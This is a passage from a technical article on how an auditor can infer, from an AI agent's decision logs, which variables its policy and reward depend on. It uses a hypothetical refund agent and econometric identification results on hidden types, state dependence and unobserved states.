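r_h(x, a) = r(x, a) + β E[h(x′) | x, a] − h(x)

At each step the agent gains β times the next state's h, and at the following step it loses the same h, discounted by β. These terms cancel along the whole run, leaving only −h of the starting state, which the agent's actions cannot change. The value of every action in state x therefore falls by h(x), so the differences between actions stay the same, and so does the policy.

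Andrew Ng and colleagues described this in 1999 as reward shaping, a way to change an agent's reward without changing its best policy. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved the corresponding result for economists' models in 2002. Kang's version of the theorem also includes the converse. If the discount factor and the transition probabilities are fixed, two rewards lead to the same policy only when they differ by a term of this form.

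The extra term can bring in a variable that the true reward ignores. Suppose the refund agent's true reward depends only on its action and the flag. After each request there is a 90% chance that the customer makes another, whatever the agent does, and this chance serves as the discount factor, so β = 0.9. Let h equal 1 if the agent has already escalated a request in this session and 0 if it has not. The new reward adds these amounts to the true one:

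| | Approve | Escalate |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier escalation | 0 | +0.9 |
| Earlier escalation | −0.1 | −0.1 |

After the first escalation, the customer makes nine more requests on average. This reward subtracts 0.1 for each of them, an average total of 0.9, which exactly cancels the bonus for the first escalation. The agent therefore behaves as if earlier escalations did not matter, which is the case under the true reward. Someone who recovered this reward from the log might wrongly report that the agent enjoys its first escalation and then dislikes dealing with the customer.

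The two rewards lead to different behaviour once the environment changes. If the chance of another request fell to 50%, an agent with the true reward would still approve 90% of requests from flagged accounts. An agent with the recovered reward would expect fewer of the later penalties and would approve only about 82% until its first escalation.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that one reward always explains the observed choices: the logarithm of the policy, log P(a | x). Anyone can write it down without solving anything. An agent with this reward expects the same value, zero, from every future state, so it has no reason to plan. For the refund agent, this reward depends on the flag and not on region. It contains exactly the variables that the policy contains, but the true reward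 may not.

It is therefore easier to identify which variables enter an agent's policy than which enter its reward. Where the log has support and records every relevant variable, an auditor can identify what the agent conditions on directly from the choice probabilities, without estimating the reward.

### Payoffs and forecasts

An auditor may still want to know why a variable matters. A variable can change an action's value by changing the immediate payoff, r(x, a), or by helping the agent forecast what comes next. Mileage plausibly does both, since an engine with 300,000 miles is expensive to run this month and will be more expensive next month.

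Rust tried to separate these effects by fitting the model with β = 0, which makes Zurcher completely short-sighted, and with β = 0.9999. When he assumed that running costs rise linearly with mileage, the far-sighted model fitted better, with a log-likelihood of −300.3 against −306.6 (higher is better). A square-root curve also favoured the far-sighted model, but with a cubic curve the two models fitted almost equally well. When Rust let the cost take any value in each of 90 mileage intervals, both models had a log-likelihood of −261.6. The evidence that Zurcher looked ahead therefore depended on assuming a simple shape for the costs.

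Even with the straight line, the evidence was weaker than it first appeared. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, reprocessed the data and found errors in the original analysis. The p-value of the key test rose from 0.053 to 0.078.

A better way to tell payoffs from forecasts is to use an exclusion restriction, which assumes that a variable affects one part of the model but not another. Suppose the manufacturer had announced that engines would cost more next year. The announcement would not have changed costs that month, so if Zurcher had responded by replacing more engines, he must have been looking ahead. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that suitable restrictions on the reward can identify the discount factor, provided the agent's expectations match the true probabilities.

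Economists more often use a normalising action, one whose reward they assume they know in every state. Suppose they set it to zero for an action a₀, and know β and the transition probabilities. Kang shows how to recover the rest:

1. The value of each state, averaged over the shocks, satisfies V(x) = β E[V(x′) | x, a₀] − log P(a₀ | x). This equation has only one solution, and the reward does not appear in it.
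2. Adding log P(a₀ | x) to V(x) gives Q(x, a₀), and the Hotz–Miller differences then give Q for every other action.
3. Subtracting the expected future value, β E[V(x′) | x, a], from Q(x, a) leaves the reward r(x, a).

Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it does not limit the behaviour the model can describe. But Rawat and Rust warn that it is far from harmless. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly, but the recovered rewards are wrong and its predictions for a new environment may be too. In the refund example, setting the reward for escalating to zero rules out the spurious 0.9 bonus. But if the agent truly earns an extra point for every northern request, whatever it does with the request, the same assumption wrongly removes region from the recovered reward.

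Some questions about the reward can be answered without normalisation. Van der Laan and colleagues show that using the log policy as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment.

### What token sampling changes

For people, the Gumbel shock is an assumption about things nobody recorded, but for language models part of it is a known feature of the software. To produce a token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes a score uᵢ for every possible token i, and the software draws one at random with probability exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ). The temperature, τ, is a setting that makes choices more random as it rises. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is the same formula economists use. Adding τ times an independent Gumbel draw to each score and choosing the token with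 the highest total would give the same probabilities.

A sampling shock is a random number drawn after the model has computed its scores, whereas Zurcher's shocks were facts about buses that he responded to. Each draw is independent of earlier ones and has the same distribution for every prompt, so the conditional independence assumption is true by construction for this kind of noise. If the auditor has the full prompt and the agent acts by producing a single token, the remaining randomness contains no hidden state variable. The auditor can also estimate the differences between scores by running the same prompt many times, without looking inside the model.

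This does not help with any part of the prompt that the log omits. An unrecorded account flag is still a hidden variable, and it is likely to persist because a conversation usually carries over from one decision to the next. The result is also limited to single tokens. If a model writes out its reasoning before acting, the probability of the action is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, and the action's log odds no longer equal the difference between two scores.

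In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two hotel rooms for a user. The 240 pairs of rooms differed in price, view, floor and four other features. The researchers fitted a logit formula to the choices and calculated how much money each feature was worth to the model. They attribute the variability in the choices to sampling noise, but they ran their main experiments at temperature zero, where the software picks the highest-scoring token, so there should be almost no sampling noise. Most of what the formula fails to predict therefore probably comes from the formula itself. For example, the model may combine features in a way that a weighted sum cannot represent.

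The three larger models, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave interpretable results and were generally willing to pay more than the human hotel guests in an earlier study. They were willing to pay more when told that the user was on a company-funded business trip, and less when told that the user was a student on a budget. The researchers dropped four smaller models. These strongly tended to pick the first room regardless of its features, and some of the fitted formulas implied that they preferred to pay more.

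### Stable preferences and sensitive choices

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. They presented each pair in both orders so that any preference for a position would cancel out. For seven models they read the scores, and for the other five they relied mainly on repeated choices.

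All twelve models were risk-averse, and their estimated risk aversion varied by a factor of nearly four. They all also favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. To check the link between preferences and choices, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets.

But the models also responded to things that should not matter. When both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one position. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two also changed the odds between those two. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on how stable these odds were. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest average, 0.122, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. The highest was 0.920, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.2.

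The logit formula implies that the odds between two options depend only on their own values, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. This property holds automatically within a single prompt. But adding a third option changes the prompt, and the AI model may then score the first two options differently. If it does, the presence of the third option is a state variable, and an auditor who recorded only the first two options would miss it.

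Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied choices that affect later rounds of a game. Three language models played games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner, in which they could contribute to a common good, help prevent a shared loss or draw on a shared resource. The researchers fitted a softmax model to these choices, with weights for the player's own earnings, the partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. It also allowed for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last action and occasional random choices.

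Separating payoffs from forecasts is difficult in practice. A model that contributes little may give no weight to its partner's payoff, or it may give no weight to later rounds. Abels and colleagues estimated both weights together, so that uncertainty about one carried over to the other. They also told the models the partner's rule, so they did not have to guess the models' forecasts of the partner's moves.

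They then compared these estimates with the results of fifteen separate tests of preferences, such as choosing how to divide money. Ten were established tests, and the researchers designed the other five. In the tests, the choices of all three models put about as much weight on the partner's earnings as on the model's own, and a high weight on the environment. In the games, the weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero and the weight on the environment was much lower.

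Differences in planning might have explained this, so the researchers looked separately at the final round, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The preferences estimated from the tests still predicted lower earnings than the models took. Estimates from one game were more useful and had some ability to predict choices in the others.

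## Can a hidden variable that stays fixed during a run be recovered?

If the refund agent's log omits the flag and has only one decision from each northern session, an agent with no flag that approves 78% of all requests would produce the same log. Two decisions per session rule that agent out, because it would approve both requests in 0.78² = 60.8% of sessions, whereas the refund agent approves both in 66.6%.

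So something links the two decisions. Suppose for now that it is a hidden variable that stays fixed throughout the session, and that, given its value, the agent makes each decision independently of the others. The value of such a variable is the session's type.

### From three decisions to two approval rates

Suppose also that there are two types. The auditor then has three unknowns, the two approval rates and the share of sessions with the higher rate, but two decisions per session give only two numbers, 0.78 and 0.666, so other agents fit them too. For example, an agent that approves 96% of requests in 64% of sessions and 46% in the rest matches both numbers exactly. A third decision per session distinguishes these agents, because the refund agent approves exactly one request out of three in 11.0% of northern sessions, while the other agent would do so in 14.8%.

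Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the probabilities that the agent approves one request, two out of two, and three out of three. For the refund agent in the north, they are 0.78, 0.666 and 0.5886. These are the first three moments of a session's approval rate r, meaning the averages of r, r² and r³ over all sessions.

Now let c be the sum of the two unknown rates and d their product. Both rates satisfy r² = cr − d. Averaging this equation over sessions gives the first line below, and multiplying it by r before averaging gives the second:

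m₂ = c m₁ − d

m₃ = c m₂ − d m₁

The solution is

c = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²) = (0.5886 − 0.78 × 0.666) / (0.666 − 0.78²) = 1.2

d = c m₁ − m₂ = 1.2 × 0.78 − 0.666 = 0.27

The two numbers that sum to 1.2 and multiply to 0.27 are 0.9 and 0.3. The average is 0.78, so the higher rate must apply in 80% of sessions. The auditor now knows both approval rates and how often the flag is on, without having seen the flag.

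This method goes back to Prony in 1795. *The Sparse Hausdorff Moment Problem, with Application to Topic Models* (Gordon, Mazaheri and colleagues, 2020) analyses it for any number of types. With k types, an auditor needs 2k − 1 decisions per session if the number of types is known, and 2k to check that there are no more than k. For the refund agent, the fourth decision provides this check. Two types with the recovered rates would approve all four requests in 1.2 × 0.5886 − 0.27 × 0.666 = 52.65% of sessions. If more than two types had produced the first three numbers, the share would be higher.

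These calculations use exact probabilities, but an auditor has to estimate them. With 5,000 northern sessions of three decisions each, the 95% margins of error would be about 0.01 for the higher rate and 0.04 for the lower one. If the rates were 0.75 and 0.45, the same precision would take about twenty times as many sessions. Gordon and colleagues cite a proof that the number of sessions needed grows exponentially with the number of types, k, for any method, even when each session is several times longer than the minimum.

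Recorded variables can reduce the number of decisions needed. Hiroyuki Kasahara and Katsumi Shimotsu proved in 2009 that three periods can reveal more than two types if the types respond differently to a variable in the data. Suppose the log shows whether each refund is small or large. Three decisions could then reveal a third type that approves 90% of small refunds and 30% of large ones, alongside two types that ignore size. Three decisions still could not reveal a third type that approves 60% of both, because its rate at either size is halfway between those of the other two types.

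### Fixed differences and the effects of earlier actions

All this assumes that the agent's earlier decisions don't affect its later ones. If they do, an agent with no flag could produce the northern approval rates of 85% after an approval and 52% after an escalation by responding to its own previous decision. If it also approved 78% of first requests, it would exactly fit the log with two decisions per session.

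Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, names the two explanations. In true state dependence, an event changes the chance that it will happen again. In spurious state dependence, people differ in some lasting way, and past events only indicate who is prone to them. One of Heckman's examples is that people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed later, and economists disagreed about why. A policy that briefly reduces unemployment has lasting benefits if unemployment itself harms people's prospects, but not if people simply differ. The corresponding question for an auditor is whether the agent's own past actions are among its state variables.

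The same question arises when an AI agent's errors cluster in certain runs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which earlier errors in a model's context lead to further ones. A manual review of failed runs found that roughly 20% of failures on the agent benchmark GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled this pattern. But errors would cluster in harder tasks even if no error led to another. Comparing retries of the same task is more informative. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which examines why agents built on small models repeat calls that have just failed, cites Yang as showing that a retry goes wrong more often when the failed attempt is still in the context than when the agent starts with a clean context.

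Heckman illustrates the difficulty with urns of red and black balls. Each person draws repeatedly from an urn, and a red ball means that the event happens. Suppose everyone starts with one red and one black ball, and after each draw returns the ball with another of the same colour, which is true state dependence. The chance of three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Suppose instead that each person only returns the ball drawn, but the urns differ, with every proportion of red from 0 to 1 equally common. The chance of three reds is again 1/4, and every other sequence has the same probability as before, so, as Heckman notes, we can't distinguish the two cases from any record of the draws.

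The coincidence depends on adding the same number of balls after either colour. If people add a ball only after drawing red, red followed by black has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and black followed by red has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. With fixed urns, the order doesn't affect the probability. An auditor can therefore compare how often an approval precedes an escalation with how often it follows one. If the frequencies differ, a fixed hidden variable cannot be the whole explanation. If they are equal, as in the refund log, both explanations remain possible.

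Heckman applied a statistical model to the employment records of married American women from 1968 to 1974. The model included both the effect of past work and lasting hidden differences between the women. Among women aged 45 to 59, having worked before made current work more likely even after allowing for those differences. Cruder ways of allowing for them greatly exaggerated the effect of past work. The hidden differences also faded over the years, so a fixed type for each woman could not represent them properly.

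### Counting the types

The identification theorems distinguish the two explanations by assuming that each decision can depend only on the session's type and the previous decision (a first-order Markov assumption). Under this assumption, an agent with no hidden type that approved the second request would approve the third at the same rate, whatever it did with the first. The refund agent approves 88% of third requests if it approved both earlier ones, but 68% if it escalated the first and approved the second. So if the assumption is right, there must be a hidden type.

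Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, turn this comparison into a way of counting types. The first step is to take the sessions in which the agent approved the second request and tabulate its first decision against its third. Each entry is a share of all northern sessions:

| | First: approve | First: escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Third: approve | 0.5886 | 0.0774 |
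| Third: escalate | 0.0774 | 0.0366 |

If there were only one type, the first decision would provide no information about the third once the second was fixed. The two columns would then be proportional, and each entry would be the product of a row number and a column number. Such a table has rank one. With several types, the table is a sum of rank-one tables, one for each type, so its rank cannot exceed the number of types. Here the ratio of approvals to escalations is 7.6 in the first column and 2.1 in the second. The columns are not proportional, so the rank is two and there are at least two types.

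The rank equals the number of types only if the types are different enough. Higgins and Jochmans assume, among other things, that no type's action probabilities are a weighted sum of the other types'. A type that approves 60% of requests would violate this assumption, because 60% is halfway between 90% and 30%. A table with two rows and two columns also cannot have a rank above two, however many types there are. The auditor can enlarge the table by recording more than the action, such as whether each refund is small or large. Each entry in a session then has four possible values, and four entries can reveal up to four types. Longer sessions also help, since six decisions with two possible actions allow four types. *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) applies the same kind of result to an outcome with three possible values, where four periods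 are enough to distinguish three types.

In a finite log, sampling error almost always keeps the columns from being exactly proportional, so the auditor has to test whether they depart from proportionality by more than chance would explain.

The second step uses a fourth decision to find the probabilities. Among sessions in which the agent approved both the second and third requests, the first and fourth decisions are distributed as follows:

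| | First: approve | First: escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth: approve | 0.5265 | 0.0621 |
| Fourth: escalate | 0.0621 | 0.0153 |

Each type contributes the same rank-one table as before, multiplied by that type's probability of approving again after an approval. To find these multipliers, the auditor treats the tables as matrices and multiplies the second by the inverse of the first. The result has rows (0.93, −0.27) and (0.07, 0.27).

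An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector whose direction the matrix leaves unchanged, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches it. Here the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.3, the two approval rates. The eigenvectors are proportional to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), the two types' probabilities of approving and escalating. Unlike the earlier calculation, this one allows each decision to depend on the one before.

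### Matching the types

These numbers describe what each type does after an approval. The auditor can repeat the calculation for sessions with an escalation in the second position, but then has to work out which results from the two calculations belong to the same type.

Higgins and Jochmans simulate a case in which this matters a great deal. In terms of refunds, one type approves 80% of requests after an escalation and 30% after an approval, so it tends to alternate. The other approves 20% after an escalation and 70% after an approval, so it tends to repeat itself. If the auditor swapped the 30% and the 70%, one type would approve 80% and 70% of requests and the other 20% and 30%. The agent's last decision would then seem to matter little, and almost all the variation would seem to come from a fixed difference between sessions.

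Kasahara and Shimotsu's result for choices that depend on the previous one does not settle this pairing. It uses people whose first, third and fifth choices are all the same. Given a person's type, the second, fourth and sixth choices are then independent, so the simple case applies again, but with six periods instead of three. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025) still requires at least six periods when the previous choice matters and three when it does not. But the argument is applied separately to each value of the first, third and fifth choices, so the types can come out in a different order each time. Higgins and Jochmans point out that in many applied papers, researchers cite the result without noticing this gap.

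In 2012, Yingyao Hu and Matthew Shum paired the types by assuming a known order, for example that the type more likely to approve after an escalation is also more likely to approve after an approval. In the simulated case, that assumption would pair them incorrectly.

Higgins and Jochmans avoid the assumption by using sessions that contain both actions. In such a session, the same type makes decisions after an approval and after an escalation, so only the correct pairing fits the sequence frequencies. Four periods are enough. The other conditions are fairly weak. The types must differ in the probability of some sequence that returns to its starting action, and at least one action must be connected to each of the others by sequences that every type can produce. In 10,000 simulated logs of 500 sessions each, the average estimates of the four approval probabilities were within 0.01 of the true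 values, with standard deviations between 0.035 and 0.058.

The refund log has a pairing problem that this method cannot solve, because no session includes both regions. In the south, the three moments are 0.42, 0.234 and 0.1674. The same formulas again give rates of 0.9 and 0.3, but the higher rate applies in only 20% of sessions. Two explanations could produce this same log. The agent might ignore region, and fewer southern customers have the flag. Or the agent might condition on region, treating the flag as a reason to approve in the north and to escalate in the south, with 80% of customers in both regions having the flag.

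### Agents that see their whole transcript

If decisions can depend on the last p decisions instead of only the last one, Higgins and Jochmans's theorem requires 3 + p periods. The context of an agent built on a language model often includes the whole transcript of the session, so every earlier decision can affect the next one. No session is then long enough for the theorem to apply.

If its memory is unlimited, an agent with no flag can reproduce the refund log exactly. It would approve 78% of first requests. As before, it would approve 85% of second requests if it had approved the first, and 52% if it had not. It would approve 88% of third requests after two approvals, 68% after one and 35% after none, and similar rules would cover longer sessions. This agent responds only to its own past decisions, like the people who add balls to their urns, so more logs of the same kind cannot distinguish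 it from the refund agent.

The rule may seem contrived, but an auditor who rejects it for that reason is relying on an assumption about how the agent works. An auditor who can delete earlier decisions from the transcript does not need that assumption, because the refund agent's approval rate would still depend on the customer's flag, while the other agent would approve 78% of every customer's requests.

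### Types that vary continuously

A hidden variable may also have many possible values. For example, the agent might see a fraud score between 0 and 100, with a different approval rate for each score. Tian, Kong and Valiant study this case in *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) without assuming how many values there are. If each session contains t independent decisions, the log determines only the first t moments of the distribution of approval rates, and different distributions can share those moments.

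They measure error by how far, on average, the estimated rates would have to move to match the true ones. With t decisions per session, no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4t), however many sessions there are. This limit is about 0.08 for three decisions and 0.025 for ten. With enough sessions, their method has an error of at most about π/t. For large t, it does better than using the share of requests approved in each session, whose error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t.

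By pooling sessions, the method can describe the population even when each session has too little data to estimate its own rate. Suppose many sessions have two decisions each, and the four possible sequences are equally common. Almost every session must then have an approval rate near 50%, because if the rates varied much, two matching decisions would be more common than two different ones. A session with two approvals therefore probably has a rate near 50%, not 100%.

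An auditor can learn more by assuming a formula for the agent's choices. Bunting (2023), in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models*, proves that four periods of data can identify a continuous distribution of types. Suppose the fraud score affects how much weight the agent gives to the refund amount. At any one amount, the log shows only the average approval rate across all scores. This average changes with the recorded variables, and under Bunting's assumptions no two distributions of weights produce the same average at every value of those variables.

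The theorem requires strong assumptions. Payoffs must be weighted sums of the recorded variables, and the unrecorded shocks must follow the Gumbel distribution behind the logit formula. If the agent chooses between two actions, at least two recorded variables must be continuous, such as the refund amount and the account's age. The type must not affect how the recorded variables change over time. These variables also cannot include the previous action, so an auditor cannot use the theorem to separate a continuous hidden variable from the effects of the agent's own past decisions. If the number of types is finite, however, the assumptions are enough to identify that number without the auditor first setting an upper limit.

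### What the recovered types represent

Once the auditor knows the rates, they can estimate which type each session belongs to. In the north, the probability that the flag is on is 99% after three approvals out of three, 84% after two, 20% after one and 1% after none. Longer sessions would separate the types more clearly.

But the names of these types, like those of any groups found from behaviour, have to come from elsewhere. For example, *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) sorts farm fields into three types by how often corn follows corn, and labels them rotators, partial rotators and corn-heavy fields. Corn follows corn 2–5% of the time in the rotators, which make up about half the fields, and 66–83% of the time in the corn-heavy fields. These names describe the planting pattern, and would be equally accurate if the cause were the soil, a contract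 or the owner's habits.

We can sometimes infer what the hidden variable represents from the probabilities. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) considers people who choose from different sets of options that the researcher cannot see. The researcher can identify these sets from three choices per person if the choices are independent given the set and the recorded variables. Similarly, an agent that never issues a refund in one group of sessions but often does in another may lack permission in the first group, or it may have permission but also a rule against using it.

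The groups may not correspond to anything the agent conditions on. Suppose the vendor runs two versions of the agent, one that approves 90% of all requests and one that approves 30%, and assigns 80% of northern sessions to the first and 80% of southern sessions to the second. The auditor would recover the same two types with the same shares, although neither version uses any information about the customer.

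## Can a hidden variable that changes during a run be recovered?

A customer's flag stays on or off for the whole session, but an agent can also condition on things that change from one request to the next. It may compute some of them from events already in the log. For example, a refund agent might approve 90% of requests until it has approved three in the session, and 30% after that. If the log has no column for the number of approvals so far, the auditor can add one by counting.

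Other changing variables depend on events that the log doesn't record. Suppose the shop's fraud team can send the agent an alert about a customer during a session and withdraw it later, and the log omits these messages. The auditor then has to infer the alerts from their effect on the agent's decisions, which requires further assumptions.

### How much the agent remembers

The auditor can find a variable that the agent computes from the log by treating the whole session history as part of the situation and grouping the histories. Two histories share a memory state if the agent would respond to any later sequence of requests with the same action probabilities. This extends the grouping that Shalizi and Crutchfield studied to behaviour over time, and it gives the smallest memory that reproduces the policy.

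Recovering the variable requires comparing the agent's later decisions as well as its next one. The agent with a limit of three approves the next request 90% of the time whether it has approved none, one or two so far, but the more it has approved, the sooner it will reach its limit. It therefore needs four memory states: no approvals, one, two, and three or more. Its behaviour does not show whether it is counting the approvals it has made or the ones it has left.

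An agent with a small memory can still act on decisions it made long ago. Suppose an agent approves 90% of requests until its first escalation and 30% afterwards. It has only two memory states, but no fixed number of recent decisions is enough to predict what it will do. In sessions where it approved the third, fourth and fifth requests, it approves the sixth 90% of the time if it also approved the first two, and 30% of the time if it escalated either. An auditor could easily miss this difference and conclude that three decisions of history are enough, because in only about 5 sessions in 1,000 does the agent escalate at least one of the first two requests and then approve the next three.

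Statisticians have developed tests for how much history matters. A decision process has order k if the next situation depends only on the last k steps (*Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process*, 2024). *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) presents a test of whether one step is enough, and uses it to choose a look-back period by combining several steps into one and testing again. The period has to be long enough to include the relevant history, but making it too long adds noise to the results. The test works with many runs or with a few long ones, such as a diabetes dataset with eight weeks of data on each of six people.

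These tests examine how the recorded situation changes, which depends on the customers as well as the agent. To test the policy itself, the auditor has to compare action rates between sessions that match over the last k steps but differ earlier. If the rates differ at every k, the log may be missing something, or the agent may have a memory like "has escalated before", which no fixed look-back can capture.

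### Beliefs about things the agent cannot see

An agent may also keep a running estimate of something it never observes, such as whether a customer is honest. Suppose it assumes that honest customers attach a receipt to 80% of their requests and dishonest ones to 40%, and starts each session at even odds. Each receipt then doubles the odds that the customer is honest, and each missing receipt divides them by three. After two receipts and one missing receipt, in any order, the odds are 4 to 3. If the log records the receipts, the agent's belief is another function of the history.

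Economists and engineers describe such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes. The agent's belief is the probability of each possible state of the world given everything it has observed and done so far. Chang, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove that, in their model, an agent can choose the best action using only the current observation and this belief. An observer who has the same record as the agent must know the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks and the reward for one reference action, as when everything is recorded. They also show that if the observer knows the number of hidden states and the agent's initial belief as well, the data identify the other rewards and how the hidden state changes.

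If the initial belief is unknown, different agents can be impossible to tell apart by their behaviour. An agent that starts at even odds and becomes more generous once the odds reach 4 to 1 behaves exactly like one that starts at 2 to 1 and becomes more generous at 8 to 1. Chang and colleagues find that a wrong initial belief does little harm to their estimates when runs are long, but longer runs would not distinguish these two agents.

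The method was applied to Harold Zurcher's buses, on the assumption that he could not observe an engine's true condition. The model's log-likelihood was 17.7% better than in earlier published results. The estimates also suggest that buses with engines believed to be in worse condition drove fewer miles and cost more to maintain. The better fit is evidence that the history mattered, but a rule that used the same history directly could fit just as well, so the fit does not show that Zurcher thought in probabilities.

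Chang and colleagues assume that the agent correctly understands how its world works. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) instead models animals as acting optimally under assumptions that may be wrong, and infers both those assumptions and the animals' changing beliefs from their actions. In the refund example, this would mean estimating how often the agent thinks dishonest customers attach receipts, which may differ from how often they actually do.

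*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) covers cases where the agent's observations are fully recorded, partly recorded or missing. The method trains controllers that are optimal under many different assumptions, then looks for the controller that best explains the recorded actions. In the 2020 version, it recovered the assumptions and rewards of a simulated agent, which the researchers already knew. This is an easier test than a real agent would provide, because the simulated agent was optimal under assumptions of the kind the method considers.

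Language models may form such beliefs without being designed to. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn* (2025) studies models that learn hidden Markov models from examples in their context. In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes over time and affects what is visible. An agent with this ability could track an unseen condition of a customer or a computer system, and the auditor would have to look for its effects across the whole transcript.

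### When the log omits what the agent saw

The best-known result on changing variables that are missing from the record comes from Hu and Shum (2012), in *Nonparametric identification of dynamic models with unobserved state variables*. Under their assumptions, five consecutive periods of data identify how the hidden and recorded variables change together. Four are enough if the process is stationary, meaning that the same probabilities apply in every period. The result gives the agent's action probabilities at each hidden value, as well as the rules by which that value changes. Hu and Shum set out five main assumptions in their 2008 working paper:

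1. The process is first-order Markov. Once we know the alert status and the recorded facts at one request, nothing earlier helps predict what comes next.
2. Feedback is limited. The previous alert status can affect the current record only through the current status or the previous record. This fails if an alert annoys customers so much that they ask for larger refunds even after the fraud team withdraws it.
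3. The data vary enough to invert. Records before and after a given moment must both carry enough information about the hidden value at that moment.
4. The eigenvalues are distinct. In practice, the link between the current record and the previous one must differ from one hidden value to another.
5. The hidden values have a known order. For example, the auditor might know that an alert always lowers the chance of approving the next request.

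They also assume that runs are independent of one another.

### The calculation for two hidden values

Suppose each prompt tells the refund agent whether an alert currently applies. Without an alert, it approves 90% of requests. With one, it approves 40% if it approved the previous request and 10% if it escalated it, and 40% if the request is the first. Half the sessions begin with an alert, and the status has a 10% chance of changing before each new request. An endless log of four-request sessions would contain these shares, where A means approve and E means escalate:

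| First and fourth decisions | Second and third: AA | AE | EA | EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 29.17% | 4.18% | 4.52% | 2.46% |
| E, A | 5.42% | 0.86% | 3.42% | 3.88% |
| A, E | 7.39% | 6.50% | 1.39% | 9.37% |
| E, E | 1.55% | 1.66% | 1.65% | 16.55% |

Each column gives a matrix with two rows, for the fourth decision, and two columns, for the first. Call it M_vw, where v is the second decision and w the third. The first two assumptions imply that it is a product of three matrices:

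M_vw = R_w D_vw J_v

R_w contains the probabilities of the fourth decision, given the third decision and the alert status at that point. D_vw is diagonal and contains the probability of making decision w after decision v, without an alert and with one. J_v contains the shares of sessions with each first decision and each alert status at the third request, given that the second decision was v. The auditor can observe only M_vw. But R_w does not depend on the second decision and J_v does not depend on the third, so the auditor can make them cancel:

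M_AA M_AE⁻¹ = R_A D_AA D_AE⁻¹ R_E⁻¹

M_EA M_EE⁻¹ = R_A D_EA D_EE⁻¹ R_E⁻¹

The first line removes J_A and the second removes J_E. Multiplying the first result by the inverse of the second removes R_E as well, leaving

R_A (D_AA D_AE⁻¹ D_EE D_EA⁻¹) R_A⁻¹

For these data, the result has rows (0.16, 4.78) and (−1.03, 6.84). Its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries of the bracketed matrix:

- Without an alert: (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 1
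- With an alert: (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 6

Each is the factor by which a previous approval multiplies the odds of approving the current request. The eigenvectors, scaled so that their entries sum to one, are (0.85, 0.15) and (0.45, 0.55). After an approval, the agent approves the next request 85% of the time if there was no alert when it gave that approval, and 45% of the time if there was. These rates differ from 90% and 40% because the alert status may change before the next request.

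Swapping the roles of approval and escalation gives the corresponding rates after an escalation, 82% and 18%. Hu and Shum use the known order to match the two sets of results, which here pairs 85% with 82%. In this small example, the results can also be matched by eigenvalue, because the swap leaves the eigenvalues at 1 for requests without an alert and 6 for requests with one.

One step remains. Let N_v be the table of first and third decisions in sessions where the second was v. If the process is stationary, the matrix

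R_w⁻¹ M_vw N_v⁻¹ R_v

contains the probability of each new alert status together with decision w, given the old status and decision v. For a customer with no alert and an approved previous request, it gives a probability of 0.81 that there is still no alert and the agent approves. The probability that there is still no alert and the agent escalates is 0.09. Adding these shows that the status has a 90% chance of staying the same, and dividing 0.81 by 0.90 gives the 90% approval rate. If the probabilities change over time, R_v is different at the two points where the calculation uses it, so the auditor needs a fifth decision to find the other version.

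Recovering the hidden variable is much harder with real logs. Hu and Shum simulated 50,000 runs with one hidden and one recorded variable, each with two values, and repeated this 200 times. On average, their estimates were within about 0.016 of those they got when they could see the hidden variable, but the standard errors were roughly 3 to 40 times as large. For one probability of about 0.15, the standard error was 0.135, so a single log of 50,000 runs would give a very imprecise estimate of it.

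### Where the method fails

If the agent ignored its previous decision, both eigenvalues would be 1 and the calculation could not separate the two alert values. The alert would then be the only link between decisions, so the log would follow a hidden Markov model and a simpler calculation using three consecutive decisions would work. The auditor would make one table of first and third decisions for sessions whose second decision was an approval, and another for all sessions. Multiplying the first table by the inverse of the second gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are the two approval rates.

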